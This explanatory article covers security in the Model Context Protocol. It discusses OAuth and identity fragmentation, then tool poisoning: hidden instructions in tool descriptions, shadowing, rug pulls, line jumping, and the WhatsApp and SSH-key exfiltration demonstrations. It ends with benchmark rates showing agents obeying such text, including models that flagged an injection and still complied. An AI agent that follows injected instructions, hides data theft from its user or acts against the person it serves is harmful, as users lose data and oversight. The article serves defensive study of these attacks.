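# Security of tool-integration protocols for AI agents: split identities, cross-server authentication and poisoned tool descriptions

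## How agents call tools, and whose identity each call carries

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides on actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model only produces text, so it needs a surrounding application to turn some of that text into calls to other programs, for example to read a mailbox, change a file or query a database. Each function the model can call this way is a tool. Until late 2024, developers mostly connected tools one at a time. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that every service needed custom authentication, data conversion and error handling.

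In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications discover and call external tools. A developer can wrap a service in an MCP server once and offer it to every application that follows the standard. Earlier retrieval systems fetched documents for a model to read. Hou and colleagues point out that a model using MCP can also change records and start processes. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to other agents rather than to tools and data.

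In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. The Model Context Protocol blog presented the move as a guarantee of vendor-neutral governance. Use has grown quickly. On 28 July 2026 the maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main software development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, reports over 400 million, a fourfold increase within the year, and more than 950 servers in the directory for Anthropic's assistant, Claude. Download counts include repeat installs by automated build systems, so they are a better guide to growth than to the number of users.

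Two features of this arrangement matter for security. First, the model reads text that each tool's operator wrote in the same context as the user's instructions. Second, the user's authority is spread across separate credentials, some of which the user never handles.

### From a tool list to a result

MCP has three kinds of participant. The host is the AI application, such as a desktop assistant or a code editor. The server is the program that offers tools. Between them sits the client, a connector that the host creates for one particular server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives the example of the editor Visual Studio Code: when it connects to the server of the error-tracking service Sentry it creates one client, and when it then connects to a file server it creates another. (Hou and colleagues describe a client that may manage several servers. Under the specification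 a client has exactly one, and the host does the joining.)

Suppose a user asks an assistant to move Thursday's meeting to Friday, and the assistant is connected to a calendar server. Before the model can use the calendar, the client must send the server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a list of tool definitions. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each definition has a name, a prose description and an input schema, which formally specifies the tool's arguments. It may also have a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations about the tool's behaviour. Each argument in the input schema can have its own prose description.

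The host then merges the tool lists from all its servers. The pseudo-code in the Model Context Protocol documentation loops over the clients, appends each server's tools to one list, and registers that list with the conversation. This puts the tool descriptions in the model's context, the text it takes as input, alongside the user's request, so text written by the servers reaches the model before any tool runs. Hosts with many servers can load the definitions gradually, which changes when the text arrives but not who wrote it.

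Once the tool definitions are in its context, the model produces a structured request that names a tool, such as `move_event`, and fills in the event and the new time. MCP's maintainers describe tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own, based on the context. They recommend that a human always be able to refuse a call and that the application show the user the inputs before sending them. Both are recommendations, so a conforming host can omit them.

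The client sends the chosen tool's name and arguments to the server in a `tools/call` message. The server moves the meeting and returns a result, usually text, though it can also include images, audio and structured data. The host passes the result to the model, which either answers the user or makes another call. This is the second point at which text from the server enters the model's context. Error messages can also bring in server text, because the maintainers recommend that clients pass tool errors to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again.

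Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another. The host keeps the full history, so a calendar server does not receive what a database server returned unless the model copies it into an argument. But servers can still influence one another through the model, which reads every tool definition in one merged list. A sentence in the calendar server's description can therefore change how the model uses the database.

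Tool poisoning exploits this. An attacker places instructions in a tool's description, schema or other metadata to make the agent act against its user. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model treats an outsider's text as a command. It differs in practice from the better-known form, in which a legitimate tool retrieves hostile text that the attacker has put in an email, a web page or a bug report. Anyone who can email the user can attempt the better-known form, but the text has no effect until the agent happens to retrieve it, at the `tools/call` stage.

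An attacker who poisons a tool needs control of a server or its definitions, which is harder than planting instructions in an email. But the poisoned text enters the context at the `tools/list` stage and stays there for as long as the host keeps the tool loaded, even if the model never calls it. Because a definition is fixed text, defenders can review it or compare it with an earlier copy before use, which they can't do with an email that hasn't arrived. The maintainers require clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but that rule doesn't mention the description, which the model relies on to choose a tool.

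### Local servers, remote servers and their credentials

MCP's origins explain much about how it handles identity. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, its designers first had in mind a single application talking to a process on the same computer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, notes that the first design had no authentication.

That local arrangement is still available as the stdio (standard input and output) transport. In Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client launches the server as a subprocess, writes one message per line to its input and reads one message per line from its output. There is no login between the two. If the server needs a password or key for some service, it gets it from its environment. In practice, this is often an API key or personal access token that the user has pasted into a configuration file.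 The subprocess normally runs with the user's rights on the machine, so a malicious local server may not need a token to do harm.

A remote server runs elsewhere and receives requests over HTTP, the protocol of the web. It typically serves many clients at once, so it has to tell its callers apart. It can do this with API keys or custom headers, but MCP's maintainers recommend OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens. Authorization is optional in MCP, so a remote server can conform to the protocol and still accept requests from anyone.

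MCP requests can also carry a `clientInfo` field with the name and version of the client software. The documentation gives its purpose as debugging and compatibility. The client fills in the field itself, so it is not evidence of who is calling.

### One OAuth login, step by step

OAuth lets a person authorize one program to use their account at another without giving it their password. It has four roles. The resource owner is usually the user. The resource server holds what the user wants to reach, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) assigns this role to the MCP server. The MCP client is the OAuth client. The authorization server handles the user's login and consent and issues access tokens, the credentials the client presents to the resource server. The authorization server and the MCP server may belong to the same organisation or to different ones.

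When a client first contacts a protected MCP server, the authorization-code flow runs as follows:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with HTTP status 401 and points to a metadata document.
2. The client reads there which authorization server to use, and fetches that server's own metadata to learn its addresses.
3. If the client has no client ID at this authorization server, it obtains one.
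4. The client opens the user's browser at the authorization server, passing along its client ID, the permissions it wants, the address of the MCP server and a one-time challenge.
5. The user logs in and approves. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a short-lived authorization code.
6. The client exchanges the code for an access token, in a direct request to the authorization server.
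7. The client attaches the token to every later request to the MCP server.

The challenge in step 4 is part of PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which protects the authorization code as it passes through the browser. The client generates a long random string *v*, the verifier, and in step 4 sends only its hash, the challenge *c* = BASE64URL(SHA-256(*v*)). In step 6 the client sends *v*, and the authorization server hashes it the same way and checks that the result equals *c*. An attacker who intercepts the code cannot redeem it without *v*, and recovering *v* from *c* is computationally infeasible.

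The permissions in step 4 are scopes, short labels such as `files:read`. In its first refusal, the MCP server can list the scopes a request needs, and the client should ask for only those. If a later operation needs more, the server returns status 403 and the client can start another round of consent.

The address in step 4 sets the token's audience, the only server that should accept the token. Without an audience, a careless or dishonest server could use a token it received from a user at another service. MCP clients must send the address whether or not the authorization server supports the parameter, and MCP servers must reject any token issued for a different server. The protection therefore depends on two programs outside the client developer's control, because the authorization server has to set the audience from the parameter and the MCP server has to check it. The Agentic AI Foundation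 makes the authorization server responsible for establishing who the caller is and what the user granted, and the MCP server responsible for checking that the token is valid there and that local policy allows the call.

Step 3, client registration, can be done in three ways. The developer can register the client in advance. The client can give a web address where it publishes a description of itself, called a Client ID Metadata Document (CIMD). This is the preferred method in the current specification. Or the client can use Dynamic Client Registration (DCR), which lets a previously unknown client register itself on the spot. South objects that open DCR fills a server's records with anonymous clients with no link to an accountable developer. He also considers a client ID too weak to identify an agent, however it was obtained.

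OAuth is mature, but MCP uses it in an unusual way. Usually, many apps ask one large provider for access to its accounts. Tigera, a network-security vendor, explains in its post *MCP’s Auth Hardening* that in MCP one host talks to many servers. Each may have its own authorization server, and the host often discovers and registers with them while running. The Agentic AI Foundation stresses that credentials from one authorization server must be used only with that server, so a host with a dozen connections may hold a dozen registrations and a dozen tokens for the same person.

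### The second connection, and the confused deputy

The login above ends at the MCP server, which often holds no data of its own. The server passes the request to a service behind it, such as a code host or a sales system, which also requires credentials. MCP's authorization rules cover the connection between the client and the MCP server. South found in October 2025 that MCP had not fully standardized a method for the connection from the MCP server to the service behind it, and that developers often relied on custom implementations.

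A developer can have the server call the service behind it with a single key for all users. Alternatively, the server can run a second OAuth login and hold a separate token for each user, which makes it a resource server to its own clients and a client to the service. This is called delegated authorization. A third option, token passthrough, is to forward the token the server received, but the specification forbids this. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that passthrough damages the records on both sides, because the MCP server may be unable to tell its clients apart and the service may log requests under an identity other than the server's.

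Any program in this middle position can become a confused deputy, which means that someone who lacks the program's legitimate authority gets it to use that authority on their behalf. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password or break encryption, because the program is already authorized to do what the attacker asks.

The maintainers give the example of an MCP server that acts as a proxy for a third-party service. The proxy lets any client register with it but uses one fixed client ID with the third party for all of them. When a user logs in and approves the proxy, the third party stores a consent cookie in the user's browser. An attacker then registers a client with the proxy, gives a return address that the attacker controls, and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the third party recognises the cookie and the client ID and skips the consent screen. The proxy completes the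 login and sends its own authorization code to the attacker's address, which lets the attacker reach the third-party service as that user. The attack works only if all of these conditions hold. The proxy can prevent it by asking the user for consent separately for each client before contacting the third party.

### Three servers and one request

Suppose Mira, an account manager, uses a desktop assistant with three connections. The first is a remote MCP server that the calendar company runs for its own service, which Mira logged in to through OAuth. The second is a local stdio server that connects to the code host using Mira's personal access token, which it takes from its environment. The third is a remote MCP server that a team at her employer runs for the customer database. Mira logs in to this server through OAuth too, but it queries the database with a single service key that it uses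 for everybody.

Mira asks the assistant to find the contact at a customer, check whether the bug they reported has been fixed, and book a call. The assistant makes one tool call to each of the three servers. The table describes the case where every party keeps a log and the access tokens identify both the user and the client.

| Party | Identity it receives | What its log can attribute | What its log cannot attribute |
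|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant (host) | Mira's login to the assistant | Her request, the model's choices, all three tool calls and their results | What each server did behind its own interface |
| Calendar's authorization server | Mira's calendar login and the assistant's client ID | That Mira granted this client certain scopes on a certain day | How the client later used the token |
| Calendar MCP server | An access token issued for this server | That this client created an event for Mira | Whether Mira's request or somebody else's text prompted it |
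| Code host | Mira's personal access token | That someone or something with her token searched the repository | Whether that was Mira, a script of hers or the assistant |
| Customer-database MCP server | A different access token, issued for this server | That this client looked up a customer for Mira | The calls to the other two servers |
| Customer database | The MCP server's service key | That the MCP server ran a query at a certain time | Which user or which client was behind it |

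This is identity fragmentation, in which one user's and one agent's authority is split across separate credentials at several servers, so that no party sees the whole chain. South uses the same phrase for a related problem, the growth of incompatible agent-identity products from rival vendors. The code host's row matches his complaint that services often log an agent's call exactly as they would log the user's own. The database's record is worse because it identifies neither Mira nor the assistant. If forty colleagues use the same MCP server, their queries all appear under one name.

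To reconstruct the request, an investigator has to line up several logs from at least three organisations. Unless a shared identifier survives every step, they can match the database query to Mira's request only by time, which stops working once several people query at once. Withdrawing access also involves several systems. If Mira leaves the company, someone must disable her logins, cancel two OAuth grants and remember the token in the configuration file. South recommends that removing an identity should propagate automatically to every connected system.

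How bad this is depends on who runs the servers. South judges that existing OAuth methods work well within a single organisation that has one identity provider, for an agent that uses several tools while its user is present. If Mira's employer ran all three servers behind its own login, their logs could at least record her under the same identity, but calls to the database would still carry the service key instead of that identity. South has stronger doubts about requests that cross from one organisation to another, as Mira's does.

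Fragmentation also makes tool poisoning harder to trace. Suppose whoever controls the calendar server's tool definitions adds an instruction to copy customer details into meeting invitations. The model follows it, looking up the details with one valid token and creating the event with another. Each token has the right audience and sufficient scope, so every OAuth check passes, and the agent is the confused deputy. The database log shows a routine query made with the MCP server's key, and the calendar log shows an event created by Mira's assistant. The instruction that connects the two appears only in the host's records, and only if the host kept a copy of the tool definitions in use that day.

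## The 2025 demonstrations of instructions hidden in tool descriptions

On 1 April 2025 Invariant Labs, a company that sells security software for AI agents, published *MCP Security Notification* (2025), which gave tool poisoning its name. *MCP Security Notification* described two experiments showing that a poisoned tool description could take control of Cursor, a widely used code editor with a built-in agent. The company also listed Anthropic, OpenAI and the automation service Zapier as susceptible, but neither experiment tested their products. It did not report how many attempts it made, so the experiments show that the attack can work but not how often. Later studies addressed that question.

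### Direct poisoning

In the first experiment, the malicious server offered a single tool that added two numbers. A server's operator controls the tool's name, description, input schema and code. The code here was harmless and returned the correct sum, but the schema had a third argument for free text, and the description contained a passage written for the model after its first line.

That passage began with a false claim that the tool would fail unless the model first read certain files. It then instructed the model to put their contents in the free-text argument. To conceal this, the rest instructed the model to fill its answer with an explanation of arithmetic and not mention the files, supposedly to avoid upsetting the user. One file was Cursor's MCP configuration, which often holds credentials for other servers, and the other was the user's private SSH key, which can give access to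 other computers.

When the user asked for a sum, the model read both files with Cursor's own file access and copied them into the third argument. Cursor then sent that argument to the server in an ordinary `tools/call` message, so the data had left before the tool added anything. The user saw the correct sum and some remarks about addition.

Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed only the tool's name and a shortened version of its arguments, and even the expanded view hid the SSH key. This approval step fails in direct poisoning because, although it comes before any data leaves, the user can't see the argument containing the key. The user's earlier decision to install the server was no better informed, since Cursor did not show the full tool description. A complete dialog would help, although Invariant points out that a model can encode the data so that a reader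 would not recognise it.

A tool may not need hidden instructions to extract information. *MCP Tools*, an article by Beretta, Carlock and Pease for the software company Elastic, describes a test of a code-formatting tool with an argument for "context". The coding assistant GitHub Copilot filled it with the project's file structure, the contents of a source file, the user's operating system and a list of available tools. The tool's description openly asked for this information as an aid to formatting. The article adds that an argument's name alone can be enough, because a helpful model may fill in whatever the name suggests. A reviewer who searches the descriptions of such tools for suspicious commands would find none.

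### Shadowing

In its second experiment, Invariant connected Cursor to two servers. The trusted server offered a tool for sending email. The malicious server again offered an addition tool, but this time the tool's description contained instructions for using the email tool. According to the description, every message had to go to one particular address for technical reasons, with the real recipient named in the body, or the application would crash and lose data.

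The user then asked the agent to email a named recipient, but the agent sent the message to the attacker's address. The agent did not mention the change in its written replies, and it appeared only in the arguments of the email call.

Nobody called the addition tool, so the host had no reason to ask for approval of it. The host asks about the email tool instead, and a user who trusts the email server has good reason to agree. The approval fails because it covers the tool that acts, while the attack comes from text belonging to another tool. The user can still catch the attack by reading the recipient field, if the host shows it in full. (Shadowing differs from a name collision, in which a malicious server offers a tool with the same name as a trusted one and the model calls the wrong tool.)

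### Rug pulls

Some clients ask the user to approve a server's tools at installation. That approval covers the definitions provided at that time, but the server can return different ones in response to the next `tools/list` request. Invariant compares this to package indexes such as the Python Package Index, where a maintainer can publish harmless software and add malicious code in a later version. The change is even easier with a remote server, because its operator can edit the definitions without changing anything on the user's machine.

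A rug pull defeats the approval at installation, even if the user read all of the original description and judged it correctly, because the description changes afterward. The client has to notice the change, but Invariant found that clients which showed the description at first did not notify users when it changed later. In *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) considered this the preventable part of the problem, since a client can show the first description and alert the user if it changes.

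The rug pull is a way of delivering poisoned text, so an attacker can combine it with either of the other two variants. When it is combined with shadowing, the user can notice very little, because they approved a harmless tool, the agent never calls it, and the visible record contains only calls to trusted tools.

### Effects before the first call

*Jumping the line*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that a malicious server can influence the model before anyone approves or even proposes a call, because tool descriptions enter the model's context at the `tools/list` stage. Trail of Bits named this "line jumping".

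Trail of Bits tested a tool description that falsely described the user's computer as running an unusual operating system on which every command needed a certain prefix. The prefix was a command that gave every account on the machine read and write access to the user's home directory. The description gave each part of the prefix an innocent meaning and presented the tool as required by compliance rules. It also listed questions for which the model should apply the instruction without calling the tool. Trail of Bits reported that the clients and models it tested, including Anthropic's Claude Desktop, followed the instruction when they used other tools.

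Trail of Bits concludes that line jumping breaks two of MCP's protections. One is the rule that the user must consent before a tool runs, which should make a tool harmless until it is called. The other is the isolation between servers, which fails because the model will carry instructions from one server to another.

The first conclusion needs qualifying because the harmful prefix takes effect only when the agent runs a command, and the host can still show that command to the user. Trail of Bits doubts that this check will help much. Many code editors let users turn on automatic execution, and people tend to ask an assistant about things they don't know well, so they may not recognise a harmful addition to an unfamiliar command.

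A description could also cause harm without a tool call, by leading the model to suggest code with subtle security flaws or to leave warnings out of a summary for an engineer. No approval dialog would appear, because there would be no call to approve. Trail of Bits presents these as possible consequences and does not report testing them.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

On 7 April 2025 Invariant Labs combined shadowing with a rug pull. Its *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an agent connected to two servers, a malicious one and one that gave it access to the user's WhatsApp account.

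The WhatsApp server was real software that a developer had published nine days earlier. *WhatsApp MCP Server* (lharries, 2025) describes its two parts. A program called the bridge logs in to WhatsApp when the user scans a QR code with their phone, and stores the message history in a database on the computer. The MCP server passes the agent's requests to the bridge or reads the database directly. Its tools include `list_chats`, `list_messages` and `send_message`.

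The attack then went as follows:

1. The malicious server offered a tool that returned a random fact of the day, with an honest description, and the user approved it.
2. The second time the server started, it returned a different description for the same tool. Invariant Labs' *MCP Tool Poisoning Experiments* (2025), the published test code, makes the switch at this second load, which avoids a new approval.
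3. The new description contained instructions for using `send_message`. The model was to replace the recipient with the attacker's number, which the text passed off as a relay, and to append the results of any earlier `list_chats` call.
4. The user asked the agent to send someone a short greeting. The agent called `send_message` with the attacker's number and the added data.
5. The WhatsApp server delivered the message, and the attacker received the data on an ordinary phone number.

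Cursor showed a confirmation dialog before step 5. It showed the recipient only as a phone number, which few people could check from memory. The message seemed to contain only the greeting, because the instructions had told the model to put a long run of spaces before the stolen data. Cursor hid its scrollbars, so the user had no sign that scrolling sideways would reveal the rest.

Invariant describes the loss as the user's entire chat history "when in context". That qualification matters because the instruction covered only the results of an earlier `list_chats` call. According to lharries, that tool lists chats with their metadata, while `list_messages` retrieves messages. The attacker gets what the model has already fetched, which may be much less than the whole database. An attacker could instead instruct the model to fetch more, but the user might notice the extra calls.

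The malicious server had no WhatsApp password, session or token, and it never contacted the WhatsApp server. It relied on the agent's existing access. WhatsApp received the message from a device the user had linked, and the stolen data stayed end-to-end encrypted until it reached the attacker.

Stricter tokens would not have changed this. The demonstration used a local WhatsApp server, which requires no token from its client, but suppose that both servers were remote and followed MCP's authorization rules to the letter. The agent would hold one access token for each. It would use the fact server's token to fetch the poisoned description, and send the WhatsApp token only to the WhatsApp server, which would find the following:

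| Check at the WhatsApp server | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the token genuine and still valid? | Yes, the user logged in normally |
| Is this server the token's audience? | Yes, the authorization server issued it for this server |
| Does its scope include sending messages? | Yes, the user granted that permission |
| Did the client obtain the token properly? | Yes, it is the user's own assistant |

The attack works without anyone stealing a token or forwarding it to the wrong service. Every check concerns the caller and its permissions, and the agent passes because the user authorized it. The token does not record whose text led the model to choose the recipient. The scope check could still limit the damage, because the server would have refused to send if the user had granted only permission to read.

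The agent is the confused deputy here. Willison applies the term to language models in general, because they tend to trust any sufficiently convincing text. Model Context Protocol requires separate consent for each client to keep a proxy from becoming a confused deputy. That would not stop the WhatsApp attack, because the only client involved is the one the user meant to authorize.

### What a malicious server could do without the agent

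One objection to these demonstrations is that they assume the user has installed a malicious server, which would compromise the user even without hidden instructions. Whether this is right depends mainly on where the server runs.

A local server normally runs with the user's own rights. Without a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, a malicious server could open the configuration file and the SSH key itself, without persuading a model to read them. The objection is therefore largely valid against Invariant's first experiment when the server is local.

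It also applies to the WhatsApp case. The message history was in a file on the same machine, which another program running under the user's account could normally read. Sending messages without the agent would require access to the bridge, and the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-10264 Detail* confirms that the bridge in lharries's software has an interface for sending them.

Another WhatsApp server, published by verygoodplugins, had a flaw that made such access easy. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the server's bridge accepted requests from the same machine without authentication before version 0.2.1. Any program running as the same user could send messages from the account and attach private files, and the entry specifically mentions neighbouring MCP servers. A malicious local server could therefore have done both without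 going through the agent.

Even when the server runs locally, working through the agent helps the attacker in two ways. First, it can get around a sandbox. The sandbox can stop the server's code from opening files, but the tool description still reaches the model, which may have its own file access. Invariant therefore says that sandboxing the server is no remedy. Second, the attacker can keep malicious behavior out of the server's code. A program that reads SSH keys looks suspicious to anyone who inspects it, but the code of Invariant's addition tool only added numbers.

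The objection fails for remote servers, because a remote server receives the arguments of calls made to it and the token issued for it, but has no direct route to the user's files or other accounts. Beretta and colleagues make the same distinction. They see access to data as the main concern with remote servers, whereas local servers put the machine itself at risk. The separation is deliberate, as the specification of 26 March 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025) already included the principle of isolation between servers six days before Invariant's disclosure.

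A remote server can get around that separation through the agent. In Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), a tool description instructs the model to send the server's operator the entire conversation so far as soon as the user types a chosen phrase, such as "thank you". The trigger could also be a kind of data, such as an API key, so that the attack runs only when the conversation contains valuable data.

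| Target | Local server alone | Remote server alone | Either server, through the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files on the user's computer | Any file the user can open, unless a sandbox prevents it | None | Files that the agent's tools can read |
| The conversation | Only its own calls, plus any record the host keeps on disk | Only its own calls | Anything in the model's context |
| Accounts behind other servers | Those with credentials or open interfaces on the machine | None | Any action that the other servers' tools offer |

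The last column is an upper limit, reached only if the model follows the instruction and neither the host nor the user stops the resulting call.

Users also treat the two decisions differently. Someone who connects a remote calculator or calendar expects its operator to see the sums or appointments, but has no reason to think that connecting it gives the operator access to their mail. A server run by an honest operator can become dangerous later, for instance if an attacker takes over a developer's account and edits the tool descriptions.

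Invariant weakened the objection further on 9 April by adding an experiment that used no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions, and the agent read it when it called `list_chats`. The agent then leaked the user's WhatsApp contacts. This is the better-known form of prompt injection, and Willison stresses that it can affect any system that combines tools with untrusted text, whether or not it uses MCP.

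Invariant found this version of the attack slightly harder. The instructions from the first WhatsApp experiment did not work unchanged, and the company had to disguise the message as the end of one chat record in the tool's output. Invariant suggested, without testing either explanation, that developers may train models to give tool outputs less authority than tool descriptions, and that outputs are less prominent in the context. If the difference is real, models are more likely to follow an attacker's instructions when they appear in a tool description, but the attacker must do the extra work of getting a server installed.

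### Microsoft's 2026 account of altered descriptions

More than a year later, in a post of 30 June, Microsoft (2026) described a rug pull against a business agent. Its incident-response team traces the techniques to Invariant's disclosure and reports that they have been used against a growing range of enterprise agents in 2026.

In Microsoft's scenario, a finance team uses Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, to help analysts with supplier invoices. The agent can access a database of approved suppliers, email, and a third-party MCP server that checks suppliers' bank details. The team's service owner approved the MCP server for production without a separate security review.

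A developer then pushes an update to the bank-details server. The tool's name and user-facing summary stay the same, but its description now contains a hidden instruction, presented as a fraud-detection requirement, to retrieve the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them and attach the summary to the next request. If the organisation's configuration does not require new approval when a description changes, the instruction takes effect at once.

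Later, an analyst asks the agent a routine question about one supplier. The agent collects the invoices and sends the summary to the server, which returns a plausible confirmation and passes the summary to the attacker. The analyst sees a normal answer, and Microsoft warns that default configurations may not raise an alert. As in the WhatsApp case, each action is within the agent's permissions. The database query runs with the analyst's rights, and the outgoing request goes to a server on the approved list. Unlike in the WhatsApp case, the agent calls the malicious tool, and the data leaves through that call.

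The scenario is a good answer to the claim that the victim has already lost. By itself, the bank-details server would have received only the details the team sent it to check. It obtained the invoices because the agent could query the database on its behalf. Microsoft says the weakness lies in the trust boundary between the systems and that the pattern exploits no vulnerability in Copilot.

The post provides limited evidence of real attacks. Microsoft says it is withholding details of any specific affected organisation, and it gives no number of cases, dates or losses. The finance story illustrates an attack pattern, and readers can't tell how closely it follows a real incident. Microsoft also sells most of the controls that the post recommends. Its statement that attackers now use these techniques deserves some weight because its incident-response team investigates attacks on customers,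 but outsiders can't check the statement or use it to estimate how common the attacks are.

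## Poisoned tools tested on twelve frameworks and eighteen models

The 2025 demonstrations did not show how often an agent obeys a poisoned tool description or which part of the agent could prevent it. The model might ignore or refuse the hidden instruction, or the framework might stop it. A framework is a code library for building agents that collects the tool definitions from each MCP server, passes them to the model and carries out the calls the model requests.

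In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, written for the AISec workshop of November 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) of the software company Dynatrace tested 18 models through 12 frameworks. From 22 to 24 July 2026, they ran 45 attack scenarios on every pairing of model and framework, for a total of 9,720 combinations, or cells. Eleven of the 12 are actual frameworks, such as LangChain and CrewAI. The other is OpenAI's API used directly, as a baseline with no framework between the tool definitions and the model.

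### How one test worked

For each cell, the researchers connected an agent to two MCP servers on the same machine. The legitimate server offered five tools, three for files and two for web requests. The malicious server offered tools whose definitions contained the attack. A shared folder held a file with a made-up secret. A separate program, the receiving server, stood in for the attacker's address and logged every request that reached it. The researchers then gave the agent a harmless task and recorded every tool call it made.

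In 26 of the 45 scenarios, the attack was in a tool's description. The others used schema fields, annotations, tool results and other routes through which a server's text reaches the model. The most successful attacks named a legitimate tool, specified an exact destination for the data and included a reason, such as compliance. Compliance demands written in Chinese or German succeeded in 66% of cells. Text hidden in invisible characters failed in all 209 cells where it was tested.

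Four scenarios are named after mechanisms such as streaming or the registration of new tools during a session, but their descriptions only claim that the mechanism is in use, and the tests never exercise it. Every test also consisted of a single user request, so the results provide little evidence about attacks that build up over a conversation.

An automatic check searched the tool calls the framework sent for the receiving server's address, the secret, or an attempt to read the planted file. A separate check searched the receiving server's log for requests that arrived during the run. A cell counted as vulnerable if either check found something. If a model wrote a malicious call but the framework never sent it, the cell counted as resistant.

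The attack success rate is the number of vulnerable cells divided by all cells with a verdict:

2,113 / (2,113 + 7,102) = 2,113 / 9,215 = 22.9%

This leaves out 237 cells that ended in an error and 268 that the researchers skipped, mostly because four frameworks did not support OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The errors have little effect on the overall rate, which would be 22.4% if they were all counted as resistant and 24.9% if they were all counted as vulnerable.

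### How many attacks delivered the secret

The 2,113 vulnerable cells range from a leak that the researchers confirmed to a step that might have led to one.

| Strongest evidence in the cell | Cells | Share of vulnerable cells | Share of all cells with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret arrived at the receiving server | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| A request arrived, but without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
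| The agent made a suspicious tool call, but no request arrived | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |

So the attack demonstrably delivered the secret in about one cell in 36. But a real attacker could have gained more than this, because nearly all of the 1,371 calls without a receipt could not have produced one:

- 1,067 calls went to tools on the malicious server itself. These tools recorded the call and returned a dummy answer without making any web request.
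- 290 calls only read the planted file, which doesn't involve the network.
- 14 calls used a tool that the scenario had told the agent not to use.

Such a call can itself leak the secret, as it did with Invariant's addition tool, so some of the 1,067 calls could have been complete leaks. Shaikh and Montaruli classify the calls by the address in each call's arguments, which leaves it unclear how many also contained the secret.

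The 290 file reads are weaker evidence because nothing left the machine. The researchers also did not run the tasks without the poisoned tools, so they can't say how often a model would have opened the file anyway. The 22.9% is best understood as the share of cells in which the agent took at least one step the attack called for, and the 2.8% as the share in which it sent the secret to an outside address.

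The measurements seem dependable. The researchers judged 1,259 transcripts by hand, including every disputed verdict, and reached the same verdicts as the automatic checks. When they ran the whole matrix a second time, the overall rate changed by 0.1 percentage points and 93.5% of the cells had the same result. Repeating the tests does not show whether the 45 scenarios resemble what attackers will do.

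### Differences between the models

The choice of model affected the attack success rate more than the choice of framework did, and about as much as the type of attack. Success rates ranged from 0% to 51.9% across attack types.

| Model | Provider | Vulnerable cells | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
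| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 10 of 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 19 of 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 77 of 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 114 of 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 233 of 533 | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 235 of 533 | 44.1% |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |

Claude Fable 5's rate depends on how one counts refusals by the provider. In about 70 cells, mostly under the frameworks CrewAI and Pydantic AI, a content filter blocked the request before the model produced any output. Shaikh and Montaruli exclude these cells as errors. The rate stays at 0.4% if they count as resistant and rises to 13.5% if they count as vulnerable. The higher number is a worst case, not a realistic estimate, since a blocked request leaks nothing. But the blocked cells provide no evidence about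 the model's own judgement, and the user's harmless task failed in them too.

Some models recognised the attack and said so. Claude Opus 4.8 issued 223 explicit refusals that cited the poisoned description. But in 4 of its 10 vulnerable cells, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the call specified in it. Four cases are too few to establish how common this is, but they show that a monitor that treats a model's warning as proof of safety would sometimes be wrong. The most vulnerable models, including Nova Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, complied without any sign of having noticed the attack.

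The researchers suggest that each provider's work on alignment (training a model to behave as intended) explains the results better than a model's size or age does. The newer Claude models did much better than the older ones, while Mistral Large 3 did much worse than Mistral Large 2. However, nobody measured the providers' efforts, and a low rate can have other causes. For example, the scenarios derive from published techniques, so newer models may have been trained on similar attacks. In *MCP-ITP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that automatically refined poisoned descriptions succeeded more often than hand-written ones, so tests with fixed scenarios can understate the risk.

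A model can also seem safe because it does little with tools. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure whether the agents completed the user's task, so their data can't distinguish a model that resists attacks from one that rarely acts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, measured both task completion and attack success. In their tests the small model Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest attack success rate of ten models, 19.7%, but it completed only 34% of the user tasks under attack. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest rate, 60.9%, and completed 86%. The two rates need not rise together, since GPT-5 completed 84% of the tasks with an attack success rate of 37%. Zhang and colleagues score each model by multiplying the share of tasks completed by the share of attacks that failed, and GPT-5 has the best score of the ten.

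### Why earlier benchmarks reported higher rates

The best-known earlier figure is 72.8%, from *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote poisoned tools, partly with the help of language models, to accompany 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. The paper reports 1,348 test cases, although its breakdown by attack type adds up to 1,497. In each case, they put the poisoned tool's definition into the model's context beside the real server's tools, gave the model an ordinary request, and recorded which tools it called and with what arguments.

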